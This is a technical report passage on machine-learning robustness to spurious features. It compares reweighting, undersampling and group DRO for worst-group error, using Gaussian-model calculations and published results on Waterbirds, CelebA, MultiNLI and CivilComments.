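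Overparameterisation acts like a penalty in this setting. Bombari and Mondelli pass the 2d input features through p random nonlinear features, with p much larger than the number of examples n, and fit the labels exactly. They prove that the predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs with penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²),

where μ₁² measures the linear part of the nonlinear function and μ̃² the rest. The nonlinear part behaves like separate noise attached to each example. The model can use this noise to fit what the original features leave unexplained, just as the noise coordinates in Sagawa and colleagues' model allow memorisation.

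With 800 input features and 2,000 examples, the hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function, gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious features. With a nearly linear activation function, the effective penalty was 0.005 and the model hardly relied on them. Reliance also remained substantial in a two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, with practically no explicit penalty. Adding random features can therefore create reliance that linear least squares on the same data would avoid. For a reweighted classifier, the effective penalty cannot replace an explicit one, because the model still fits every label and the weights multiply errors of zero.

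### Must every interpolating classifier use the spurious feature?

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a result that seems to rule out the results above. Their data have two groups of sizes n₊ and n₋. When each input is multiplied by its label, the first group has mean μ_c + μ_s, like the majority in the Gaussian model, and the second has mean μ_c + θμ_s, with θ between −1 and 1. At θ = −1 the second group is the minority of the Gaussian model. At θ = 0 the spurious feature carries no information about the label in that group. Wald and colleagues measure the highest error over all θ from −1 to 1. For a linear classifier this occurs at θ = −1 or θ = 1, so it equals the worst-group error.

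They define the normalised margin as the smallest training score divided by ‖w‖√d, when the noise has unit variance. Their theorem says that for suitable signal strengths and a large enough dimension, three things are true, each with probability at least 99%:

- The averaging classifier separates the training data with a normalised margin above 1/(4√n).
- Any classifier learned from the data that separates them with normalised margin γ has a worst-group error of at least one half.
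- A different method, which doesn't insist on separating the data, has a worst-group error below any chosen target.

Robust classifiers that separate the data exist in this setting, and μ_c itself is one, but they are hard to find. Wald and colleagues draw the directions of the mean vectors at random, so in high dimensions any part of w outside the span of the training examples is almost useless. The search is therefore limited to weighted sums of those examples.

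This report's own calculation shows why such sums can fail. If w is scaled so that the squares of its coefficients add up to 1, then in high dimensions a normalised margin of γ requires a coefficient of about γ on every example. The first group's coefficients have a sum B₁ of at least n₊γ, and the second group's have a sum B₂ of at most √n₋. The core part of the mean score is R_c(B₁ + B₂), and the spurious part is R_s(B₁ + θB₂). Once the spurious part is as large as the core part, the worst-group error is at least one half.

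At θ = 0 the second group can't cancel any of the spurious part. The classifier fails whenever

R_s/R_c ≥ 1 + √n₋/(n₊γ),

which is the theorem's condition up to a constant. At θ = −1 the second group subtracts its share, and the spurious part can vanish if n₊γ is no larger than √n₋. A robust classifier is then still possible, provided that it accepts a small margin on the majority.

This difference appears in the theorem's requirement that θ be greater than −n₊γ/√(288n₋). When the margin γ is close to zero, the theorem therefore covers only groups in which the spurious feature is absent or still agrees with the label. It covers a minority at θ = −1 only if γ is above about 17√n₋/n₊. The theorem also limits γ to 1/(4√n) and requires more than 65 examples in each group, so by our calculation the majority must then be at least about 4,600 times as large as the minority and contain more than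 300,000 examples.

The VS-loss with multipliers proportional to group size reduces the margin in question. Its classifier has coefficients roughly proportional to 1/n₊ and 1/n₋, so its normalised margin on the majority is about √n₋/n₊, a seventeenth of the smallest margin that the theorem covers at θ = −1. The results also differ in the relative strength of the features. The table gives the conditions in common notation, omitting constants except where they matter.

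| | Behnia and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Wald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Low error is possible | Low error is possible | Error of at least one half |
| Relative strength | R_c ≥ R_s | R_c = R_s | R_s/R_c above C(1 + √n₋/(n₊γ)), with C > 1 |
| Strength required | R_c above log n | R₊ above n² log n | R_c above n/(γ²n₊²) |
| Dimension | above nR₊ and n² log n | above nR₊ | above nR_s |
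| Group sizes | at least one minority example | at least one minority example | over 65 in each group, and a ratio of about 4,600 if θ = −1 |
| Classifiers covered | VS-loss, Δ proportional to group size | Polynomial loss, cubed weights | All with normalised margin above γ |

The positive and negative theorems have similar dimension requirements, so high dimension alone doesn't determine whether the classifier learns the minority. The positive theorems assume a core feature at least as strong as the spurious one, while the negative theorem assumes a spurious feature that is stronger by a constant factor, so no dataset satisfies both sets of conditions.

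Wald and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They split each group's data in half and use the first half to compute an averaging classifier for each group, w₁ and w₂. They use the second half to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and return v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. They choose these numbers to maximise the total score on the correct side, subject to the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| being 1 and to positive examples having the same mean score in both groups.

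With unlimited data in the second stage, the equal-score condition becomes v₁ + θv₂ = 0, which removes the spurious mean. If θ = 0.5, the result is w₂ − 0.5w₁. The first group's examples enter with a negative coefficient, so their noise pushes them towards the wrong side and the classifier may no longer fit them. If θ = −1, the case that matters for a contradicting minority, the result is w₁ + w₂, which is the inverse-frequency averaging classifier computed on half the data (our calculation). Although the method was designed to avoid interpolation, in this case it gives a classifier that can fit all the examples it averages.

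Wald and colleagues prove that the method's worst-group error is below Q(t) when θ differs from 1 by more than 0.1 and several conditions on signal strength hold. The main condition is that R_c is at least of order t√(d/n_min), where n_min is the size of the smaller group. The method therefore needs at least on the order of t²d/R_c² minority examples, the same order as inverse-frequency weighting.

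The test of the two-stage method used 800 examples in the first group and 100 in the second, with θ = 0 and a spurious mean vector twice as long as the core one. Five established methods for removing spurious features improved on ordinary training in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all five fitted every training example and lost their advantage, while the two-stage method stayed accurate.

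On Waterbirds, Wald and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to random features of a frozen image network and added a penalty on the difference in false-negative rates between the two backgrounds. With the standard one-stage method, the penalty worked only with fewer than about 1,000 features, the point at which the classifier began to fit every image. With the two-stage method, it reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. Both stages used all the training images, so the gain came from applying the penalty when fitting only two numbers, not from held-out data.

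## Is it better to weight minority examples or to discard majority ones?

Discarding is better when the classifier separates its training data and training runs to convergence, because the weights then have no effect on the result. Weighting is better when the weights still affect the result, because it uses all the data. The worked example, with ten minority examples among 200, shows both cases. With inverse-frequency weights on the logistic loss, the max-margin classifier still has a minority error of 26%. Discarding 180 of the 190 majority examples lowers this to 4%. The averaging classifier, where the weights have their full effect, reaches 0.9% without discarding anything (our calculation).

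### Discarding on separable data

The max-margin classifier depends only on the training set, so undersampling can change it. In Sagawa and colleagues' memorisation model, discarding majority examples removes most of the penalty for relying on a noisy core feature. In the same model, balancing a dataset with a 5% minority lowers minority error from 79% to 16%.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the two approaches, reweighting and discarding, on CelebA. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest left 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted model trained on all the images, a very narrow network, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%, so discarding 97% of the data did not raise the average error here.

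Undersampling also reversed the effect of model size, so that larger models had lower worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the simulated data. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work on classes of unequal size had usually found reweighting at least as good as undersampling. Their results agree only for models too small to fit every example.

### Why a larger group pushes the boundary

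*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) gives a different explanation, which does not depend on memorisation. It starts with two classes of unequal size and an input that is a single number. The max-margin boundary then lies halfway between the two closest training examples of opposite classes. These are the most extreme examples of their classes, and the one from the larger class is usually more extreme.

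Suppose the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and there are 10,000 majority examples with mean −4 and 100 minority examples with mean +4. The largest noise value is typically about 3.7 among 10,000 examples and 2.3 among 100. The closest majority example is therefore near −0.3 and the closest minority example near 1.7, so the boundary midway between them is at about 0.7 instead of 0. The minority error is Q(3.3), or 0.05%, while a boundary at 0 would give 0.003%. After undersampling, the boundary is at 0 on average but varies by about 0.3 between samples, so a typical worst-class error is 0.01% (our calculation).

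Uniform noise behaves differently because it is bounded. With enough examples, both classes have a member very close to the bound, and the extra majority examples hardly move the boundary. If the noise is uniform on an interval of length 1 and the classes just touch, the boundary is off by about 1/(2m) on average, where m is the number of minority examples. We calculate that when the majority is much larger, this error has the same distribution with and without undersampling, so discarding majority examples makes no difference.

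Chaudhuri and colleagues also explain why standard learning theory doesn't predict the effect. Its usual bounds cover every classifier that fits the training data. Removing examples can only enlarge that set, so the bounds get worse when data are discarded. Explaining the effect therefore requires analyzing the particular classifier that training produces.

Their explicit error bounds for Gaussian classes establish the direction of the effect but give little information about its size. By our calculation, undersampling has a better bound than ordinary training only when the majority is more than 10¹⁴ times as large as the minority.

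#### Spurious features

With a spurious feature, unequal tails change the direction of the weight vector instead of the position of the boundary. Take a weight vector w of length 1, and let M₊ and M₋ be the most extreme noise in the majority and the minority. The lowest training scores in the two groups are then about

w·(μ_c + μ_s) − M₊ for the majority,

w·(μ_c − μ_s) − M₋ for the minority.

The max-margin classifier makes the smaller of the majority and minority scores as large as possible. If M₊ and M₋ are equal, any weight on the spurious feature lowers one of the two scores, so the best w uses only the core feature. If M₊ exceeds M₋ by at least 2√R_s, the majority has the lower score whatever the direction of w. The minority examples then have no influence, and training produces μ_c + μ_s, the same classifier it would find without them.

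Chaudhuri and colleagues prove both results for noise that is the same in every direction, with small correction terms in the conditions. Gaussian noise can satisfy the second condition because M₊ − M₋ can stay large as both groups grow. Uniform noise leads to the core-only classifier, so undersampling isn't needed to remove reliance on the spurious feature.

The condition for Gaussian noise requires a weak spurious feature. In one of the paper's examples, the minority count is a power of the majority count. If it is the square root, we calculate that the condition holds only when R_s is below 1.4% of R_c. With 10,000 majority and 100 minority examples, M₊ − M₋ is about 1.4, so R_s can be at most 0.49.

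Stronger spurious features also do harm, but the harm is bounded. For intermediate cases, the two expressions above give a spurious weight of (M₊ − M₋)/(2√R_s), with w still of length 1. By our calculation, if R_c = 16, the minority error peaks at about 0.15% when R_s is near 3 and settles at 0.05% as R_s grows, against a floor of 0.003%. These errors are all tiny because a few coordinates can separate 10,000 examples only if the core feature is nearly free of noise.

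Chaudhuri and colleagues extend the group results to inputs with many additional noise coordinates, under the same kind of condition on M₊ − M₋. But their theorems keep the dimension fixed as the number of examples grows, and require the most extreme noise to be nearly the same in every direction. The worked example, with 200 examples in 100,000 dimensions, doesn't meet this requirement, because the most extreme noise is about 3 in a typical direction but about 316 along the noise vector of a training example. Discarding helps there because equal groups get equal coefficients in the max-margin classifier and their spurious contributions cancel, not because the tails are unequal.

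Chaudhuri and colleagues took networks already trained on the photo datasets Waterbirds and CelebA and retrained the last layer on balanced subsets. They repeated the comparison using only the four directions in which the last layer's inputs vary most.

| | Worst-group error, full data | Worst-group error, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all 2,048 inputs | 37% | 12% |
| Waterbirds, four directions | 34% | 11% |
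| CelebA, all 2,048 inputs | 64% | 17% |
| CelebA, four directions | 60% | 17% |

The benefit doesn't depend on having thousands of dimensions. Histograms of the leading directions also look more like long-tailed than uniform distributions, as the explanation requires. However, ordinary training relies on a spurious feature even with unlimited data in a few dimensions, because doing so lowers the average loss. The comparison doesn't include a weighted classifier on the same four directions, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

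### What discarding costs

For the averaging classifier, weights always have their full effect, so it shows the price of discarding on its own. After undersampling, the averaging formula gives both groups an error of

Q( R_c / √(R_c + d/(2n₋)) ).

In the worked example this is 4.0% with undersampling, compared with 0.9% with inverse-frequency weights. With weighting, the majority's half of the signal comes from 190 examples, whose noise largely averages out, whereas with undersampling it comes from only ten, which carry as much noise as the ten minority examples.

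Undersampling does as much harm as losing almost half of the minority examples. Weighting with five minority examples and all 190 majority examples would give about the same 4%. Undersampling needs 19 minority examples to get below 1%, while weighting needs ten.

In this model, undersampling at most halves the effective sample size relative to weighting. Weighting has an effective sample size of 4n₊n₋/n, which is always less than 4n₋, while undersampling has 2n₋. With a million majority examples and ten minority ones, discarding 999,990 majority examples therefore reduces the effective sample size by less than half. This is the main reason undersampling can compete with methods that use all the data.

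Keeping a few extra majority examples without weighting them doesn't help. When the features are equally strong, each majority example adds noise to the minority scores without changing their mean. With 20 majority examples instead of 10, the minority error rises from 4.0% to 7.9%. Keeping fewer than 10 raises the majority error instead, to 16% with 5 examples.

Averaging classifiers trained on different balanced subsets makes use of the discarded data, even when the classifiers ignore weights. We can split the 190 majority examples into 19 sets of ten, train a max-margin classifier on each set together with the same ten minority examples, and average the 19 weight vectors. Each classifier gives all its examples roughly equal coefficients. Since the minority examples appear in every training set and each majority example in only one, the average gives each minority example about 19 times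 the weight of each majority example, and its error is about 0.9%. Our calculation assumes the nearly perpendicular noise of the worked example.

With the logistic loss, the better method depends on the penalty λ on the weight vector. Undersampling gives an error of about 4% at any penalty, because it makes the groups equal in size before training. By our calculation, inverse-frequency weighting becomes more accurate than undersampling at a λ of about 440, where a minority example has roughly five times the coefficient of a majority example. Below that penalty, discarding most of the majority examples gives a lower error.

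### Weighted least squares with fewer dimensions than examples

When d is below n, weights change the least-squares solution even without a penalty. For this range, Stromberg and colleagues derive the weight that gives two unequal classes the same error. With n₊ and n₋ as the class sizes, their formula simplifies to

minority weight = (n₊ − d/2) / (n₋ − d/2),

where each majority example has weight 1. With few dimensions this is the usual ratio n₊/n₋. As d grows, the weight has to be larger.

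The d/2 comes from overfitting. Including an example in the training set shrinks its residual by some fraction h, compared with the residual from a model that had not seen it. In least squares with d coefficients, leaving aside the intercept, the values of h over the training set add up to d. The equations imply that each class accounts for half of this total at the weight that equalises the errors. The minority then has the influence of n₋ − d/2 examples on the intercept, and the majority has that of n₊ − d/2. The weight has to make these influences equal.

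As n₋ falls toward d/2, overfitting removes almost all of the minority examples' influence, and the weight they need tends to infinity. No finite weight works once n₋ reaches d/2, or equivalently once d/n reaches twice the minority share.

The theorem concerns unequal classes, but it also applies to one case with a spurious feature. An intercept is an input coordinate that always equals 1, so multiplying it by the label gives +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A noiseless spurious feature, multiplied by the label, differs between the majority and minority groups in exactly the same way. This report therefore extends the least-squares results to groups whose attribute can be read without noise. For a noisy spurious feature, the results are only a guide.

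#### A worked comparison

Stromberg and colleagues treat undersampling, which discards majority examples, as the same problem with equal classes and fewer examples. It raises the ratio of dimensions to examples from d/n to d/(2n₋), so the remaining data are easier to overfit. The first row of the table uses their example with a minority share of 20%, where d is a fifth of n and the error floor is 2.3%. The second row changes only the minority share, to 11%, just above the 10% at which the formula no longer holds. All the errors were calculated for this report from their equations.

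| Minority share | No weights | Ratio of class sizes | Formula's weight | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.4% | 5.65% (weight 4) | 5.5% (weight 7) | 9.1% |
| 11% | 20% | 7.7% (weight 8.1) | 9.4% (weight 79) | 29% |

At a 20% minority share, undersampling barely improves on unweighted training, because it balances the classes but leaves only two examples per dimension. At 11%, it leaves only 1.1 and does worse than unweighted training, because unpenalised least squares is noisiest when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. A ridge penalty would reduce this problem, so the 29% result is evidence against combining undersampling with plain least squares, not against discarding majority examples in general.

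Choosing between the formula's weight and the ratio of class sizes matters much less than choosing between weighting and discarding. Stromberg and colleagues say that the formula's weight strongly outperforms the ratio in the 20% case, but the gain is less than 0.2 percentage points. In the 11% case the formula's weight is clearly worse. It still equalises the two class errors, but by putting so much weight on a few examples that their noise raises both.

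This is compatible with the paper's optimality theorem, which assumes that a larger minority weight always lowers the minority error and raises the majority error. The paper reports that this assumption holds in its simulations, and an appendix shows that the best weight is smaller than the formula's when the classes are far apart. The 11% case shows that the assumption can also fail at moderate separation when the minority is barely large enough, which makes equal errors a poor target.

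#### The image experiments

To test the formula on photographs, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer with a range of minority weights, ten times for each weight, on different random subsets of the images. They did this for the straight-hair task in CelebA and for telling aeroplanes from trucks in CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. Aeroplanes made up 9% of the images in the second task.

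The formula depends on d, and using the number of inputs to the last layer would make d far too large, because most of those inputs carry almost no variation. Stromberg and colleagues therefore used the number of directions needed to capture 99% of the variance, which was three for CelebA and two for aeroplanes and trucks.

With 20 retraining images, the formula gives straight hair a weight of 5.3, compared with 3.8 from the ratio of class sizes. For aeroplanes it gives 21.5 instead of 10.1 (our calculation). Stromberg and colleagues report that using the larger weights greatly reduced worst-class error on CelebA and gave a more balanced classifier on CIFAR10, though the CIFAR10 results were noisy because a sample of 20 contains only one or two aeroplanes. With 1,000 CelebA images, the formula and the ratio give nearly the same weight, but neither weight was the best. They suspect this was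 because the retraining and test images differed slightly or the network generalised poorly.

A further CIFAR10 test used deer and horses, with a 17% minority and nine effective dimensions. Twenty images contain about 3.4 minority examples, fewer than the 4.5 that the formula requires. As predicted, none of the weights tested, up to 60, made the two class errors equal.

These experiments on photographs compare different weights but don't include undersampling, so the claim that weighting beats discarding below n dimensions rests on the Gaussian theory.

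### Results on the standard benchmarks

*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2023) proves that no method can improve much on undersampling in certain worst cases. It also includes a table of published results comparing undersampling with the best other method on four datasets with unequal groups: Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, a model detects toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group identity such as a religion.

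All the figures for these four datasets come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), in which Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues fine-tuned the image network ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. The next table gives their results as worst-group errors. We used their group sizes to calculate the share of the data that undersampling keeps.

| Dataset | Data kept by undersampling | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Undersampling | Group DRO |
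|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 3.4% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 14.4% | 13.1% |
| Waterbirds | 4.7% | 14.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 12.9% |
| MultiNLI | 4.4% | 32.4% | 30.4% | 31.1% | 22.0% |
| CivilComments | 19% | 38.7% | 28.0% | 28.2% | 30.1% |

Reweighting and undersampling differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. Their standard deviations over five runs were 0.8 to 2.3 points, so the table doesn't show that either is better. Idrissi and colleagues ran a statistical test on the three methods that use attribute labels and found only one clear difference, the advantage of group DRO on MultiNLI.

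The near-tie on CelebA contrasts with the ten-point gap that Sagawa and colleagues found. They had to use a small model for reweighting, because large ones fitted every image and lost the benefit of the weights. Idrissi and colleagues reweighted a large network pretrained on other photographs, tuned its penalty, and chose the best epoch by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with attribute labels. Their worst-group error was 15.7%, close to the 15.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reached by undersampling. Most of the earlier advantage of discarding therefore probably arose because training had cancelled the effect of the weights.

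A small simulation by Idrissi and colleagues shows how much reweighting depends on when training stops. Each input had one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate with a larger scale, and 1,200 noise coordinates. The core coordinate was clean enough to separate the classes almost perfectly. Undersampling led the classifier to use the core coordinate. Reweighting did too, but its worst-group accuracy fell as training continued, so it worked well only with careful early stopping.

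On the real datasets, choosing the stopping point well requires attribute labels for the validation data. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 17.2 points for reweighting and 10.4 points for undersampling. They recommend trying undersampling first because it is more stable in long training runs and less sensitive to the penalty. It was also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for reweighting.

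That advice applies when the training data have attribute labels. Without them, one can still balance the classes, and weighting did this better than discarding. Reweighting by class had an average worst-group error of 23.8% across the four datasets, compared with 26.5% for ordinary training and 30.4% for discarding examples from the larger classes. Discarding did the most harm on CivilComments, where the error was 48.8%, compared with 32.5% for weighting. Equal classes can still contain very unequal groups, so discarding examples to balance the classes loses data without removing the spurious correlation.

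In Chatterji and colleagues' table, undersampling also trails the best method by more on the two datasets with unequal class sizes. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR10, the best method had an accuracy of 87.8% and undersampling had 84.6%. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 59.5% and 53.1%.

MultiNLI is the one dataset with unequal groups where undersampling falls far behind the best method. Reweighting keeps all the training data and does almost as badly, so undersampling's loss of 96% of the data probably isn't the main reason. Both trail group DRO by eight to nine points. Idrissi and colleagues suspect the spurious feature is responsible, since negation words help a classifier on only a small part of the data. By our count from their group sizes, about 7% of the training pairs have a negation word in the second sentence.

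## Does group DRO need fewer minority examples than reweighting?

In the Gaussian model, group DRO does not need fewer minority examples than reweighting. With unlimited data, group DRO and equal group weighting find the same classifier. With few minority examples and many dimensions, the basic form of group DRO needs several times as many minority examples as reweighting, because it sets group weights by training loss, which is misleadingly low for a small group with a large weight. Group DRO does have an advantage when one group is harder to classify than another, which may be why it beats reweighting by eight points on MultiNLI.

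### How training sets the group weights

Group DRO looks for the weight vector w that minimises

max over g of L_g(w),

where L_g is the average training loss of group g. This is the same as minimising the weighted sum Σ q_g L_g(w) under the worst possible group weights q_g, which are non-negative and add up to 1. Sagawa and colleagues introduced an algorithm in 2019 that adjusts w and the group weights in turn:

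1. Start with equal group weights.
2. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances for all groups, and then pick a training example from it.
3. Multiply q_g by e^(η·loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Move w one gradient step down the loss of that example, with the step multiplied by q_g.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the two groups have losses of 1.0 and 0.2. After 100 draws from each group, the first group's weight has grown by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2, relative to the second's. The weights settle when the losses are equal, or when the group with the lower loss has almost no weight left.

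Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which switched to the worst group at every iteration, was unstable in some settings. Their algorithm changes the group weights gradually instead. They prove that, with a convex loss, averaging the model parameters w over T steps gives a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the lowest possible. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

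For a convex loss, they also prove that some fixed set of weights gives the group DRO solution. Group DRO is then a form of reweighting that finds its weights during training. For a nonconvex loss, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

### Why the two methods agree with unlimited data

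In the Gaussian model, the fixed weights that match group DRO are equal group weights. The following proof is ours. Let L₊(w_c, w_s) and L₋(w_c, w_s) be the expected losses on the majority and the minority. After multiplication by the label, the groups differ only in the sign of the spurious mean, and the spurious noise is symmetric around zero. Reversing the sign of w_s therefore swaps the two losses:

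L₊(w_c, −w_s) = L₋(w_c, w_s).

Let F be either the average of the two losses, which equal weighting minimises, or their maximum, which group DRO minimises. Swapping the losses leaves F unchanged. F is also convex, because the logistic loss is convex and both averages and maxima preserve convexity. The point (w_c, 0) lies halfway between (w_c, w_s) and (w_c, −w_s), so

F(w_c, 0) ≤ ½F(w_c, w_s) + ½F(w_c, −w_s) = F(w_c, w_s).

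Setting the spurious weight w_s to zero therefore never raises either objective. With the logistic loss, it lowers both unless w_s is already zero. Once w_s is zero, the two groups have the same loss, so the average and the maximum are the same function of w_c. Both methods then choose the same w_c, which points along μ_c, and reach the floor of Q(√R_c).

### When one group is harder than the other

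The proof fails if the groups differ in more than the sign of the spurious mean. Suppose there is one core and one spurious coordinate, each with a mean of length 1 and a noise variance of 1, except that the minority's core coordinate has a noise variance of 4. With the squared loss and unlimited data, a classifier trained with equal group weights still doesn't use the spurious coordinate. Group DRO raises the minority's share of the weight to 59%, and the classifier then uses the spurious coordinate in the direction that favors the minority. This lowers the worst-group error from 30.9% to 26.5%.

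Wrong labels can make group DRO worse than equal weighting. Suppose all noise variances are 1 again, the true minority share is 5%, and 1% of all training labels are wrong. A majority example with a wrong label looks like a minority example because its attribute contradicts the recorded label. These examples make up 16% of the recorded minority group and keep its loss high. Group DRO therefore gives that group more weight, which pushes the classifier too far towards the reversed spurious feature. The table gives the errors on correctly labelled test data, all calculated for this report.

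| | Equal weighting, majority | Equal weighting, minority | Group DRO, majority | Group DRO, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier core feature in the minority | 15.9% | 30.9% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| 1% of labels wrong | 18.0% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% |

Group DRO therefore helps when a group's high loss means it needs more weight, and does harm when the high loss comes from wrong labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, describe a similar problem with methods that use high loss to find minority examples. They set the weights before training instead, based on how well each training example matches a small, correctly labeled reference set of mostly minority examples. They report state-of-the-art worst-group accuracy, including when the wrong labels are concentrated in minority groups.

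### Why a small group's training loss is misleading

With few minority examples, chance alone can make one group look harder than the other. For example, the core-only classifier at R_c = 1 has a true error of 15.9% in both groups. On ten minority examples, it has an 18% chance of making no mistakes and a 6% chance of making at least four (our calculation). Group DRO would change the weights in response to either result, although neither group is harder.

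Overfitting is a larger problem because it systematically lowers a small group's training loss. In the worked example, a classifier trained with inverse-frequency weights and a strong penalty on the length of w gives new examples from both groups a mean score of 250, on the scale used for the averaging classifier. Each training example's own noise adds to its score, which raises the mean training score to about 780 in the majority and 10,250 in the minority.

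The groups are equally hard, but the minority has a much lower training loss. Group DRO therefore moves weight back to the majority until the two training losses are equal. By our calculation, a minority example ends up with 1.44 times the coefficient of a majority example, the same ratio as in the max-margin classifier. The minority error is again about 26%, compared with 0.9% for inverse-frequency weights under the same strong penalty. Group DRO would need about 40 minority examples among 200 to get this error below 1%, whereas reweighting needs ten. A weaker penalty doesn't help, because equal training losses still lead to almost the same classifier.

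Sagawa and colleagues propose a correction for this kind of overfitting. They minimise

max over g of (L_g(w) + C/√n_g),

where n_g is the size of group g and C is a constant chosen by tuning. The added term estimates how far the group's test loss will exceed its training loss. It takes its dependence on size from standard generalisation bounds, which also shrink with the square root of the number of examples. A small group must then reach a lower training loss than a large one. Adding the same terms to the reweighted loss would change nothing, because they don't depend on w.

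In the worked example, with a penalty equivalent to λ = 10,000 in the earlier table, we calculate that C = 0.68 restores equal group weights and reduces the minority error to 1.0%. The right C depends on the penalty, so users have to tune it on validation data that include the minority.

The correction also reduced worst-group error on photographs. In a strongly penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower in the largest. The correction cut the worst-group error from 15.4% to 9.5%, while the average error rose from 3.4% to 6.3%. On CelebA, where the gaps between training and test accuracy varied less, the worst-group error fell from 13.3% to 12.2%. On Waterbirds, worst-group validation accuracy was highest at C = 2. At C = 4, the small groups improved but the large ones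 got worse.

### What happens on separable data

Fixed weights lose their effect when training on separable data runs to convergence. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that group DRO generally has the same problem, even though it keeps changing its weights. Their theorems cover every method that follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the training losses.

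The argument is shortest for the squared loss. Every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to w, whatever the example weights are, so the total change in w lies in the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such change makes w fit every target. Any method that updates w this way and drives the training loss to zero must converge to that solution, so the example weights can affect only the path w takes to it.

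For the logistic loss, Zhai and colleagues assume that no example's weight tends to zero. Under this assumption, if the training loss tends to zero and the direction of w converges, it converges to the max-margin direction. They prove that both conditions hold when the inputs are linearly independent, the weights converge to positive values and the learning rate is small enough.

The paper doesn't prove that group DRO's weights settle, but it reports that they did in a small experiment. The experiment trained a linear classifier with 784 weights on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, reweighting and group DRO all reached the same weight vector under the squared loss. Adding a weak penalty on the vector's length made no difference. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the methods reached different solutions and the training loss stayed above zero.

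These theorems do not cover the size correction. We argue that once both training losses are close to zero, the smaller group always has the higher corrected loss, so the larger group's weight keeps shrinking.

Zhai and colleagues also prove that, for very wide networks trained with the squared loss, if the penalised model's training loss is below ε, its outputs differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. They conclude that a penalty must significantly reduce training performance to be useful. For classification, reduced performance must mean a higher training loss, but not necessarily a higher training error, as the strong penalty in the worked example showed.

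### The experiments of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues had already seen the effect of regularisation in neural networks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on MultiNLI. For the strong penalty, they raised the coefficient from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives their worst-group test errors.

| Dataset and training | Average loss | Group DRO |
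|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 78.7% | 15.4% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.3% | 14.0% |
| CelebA, standard | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 62.2% | 13.3% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 75.0% | 11.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 34.3% | 33.6% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 34.0% | 22.3% |

Under standard training, all the models fitted their training data almost perfectly, and group DRO gave no benefit on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, but group DRO led by 17 points on Waterbirds. The convergence theorems don't rule this out, since these networks may still have been far from the limit those theorems describe.

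Strong penalties and early stopping helped only in combination with group DRO. When a model trained on the average loss could no longer fit every example, it failed on the smallest groups first. On Waterbirds with early stopping, such a model misclassified 92.9% of the training images in its worst group.

These results compare group DRO with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with reweighting, which they implemented by sampling every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping point for both methods, and also tuned the size correction for group DRO.

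| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 36.3% | 12.0% | 8.6% |
| CelebA | 52.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| MultiNLI | 33.6% | 35.2% | 22.3% |

Most of the improvement on the photo datasets therefore came from giving the groups equal influence, which reweighting also does. In the later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting did slightly better than group DRO on Waterbirds. Group DRO's large advantage on MultiNLI appeared in both studies. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that some groups in MultiNLI are easier to fit than others, so equal weights overemphasised the rarest group. This matches the Gaussian example with unequal noise, where the best weights were also unequal.

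### Results with eight images per minority group

The 2019 datasets had between 56 and 1,521 training examples in the smallest group. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested group DRO with far fewer. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with eight in each minority group. They compared group DRO with last-layer retraining on groups of equal size, which amounts to undersampling for the last layer alone.

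The study used five image datasets:

- **Squares:** artificial images in which the brightness of a small square determines the label and the brightness of the background is spurious.
- **CelebA Smiling:** portraits with an added watermark whose opacity is spurious.
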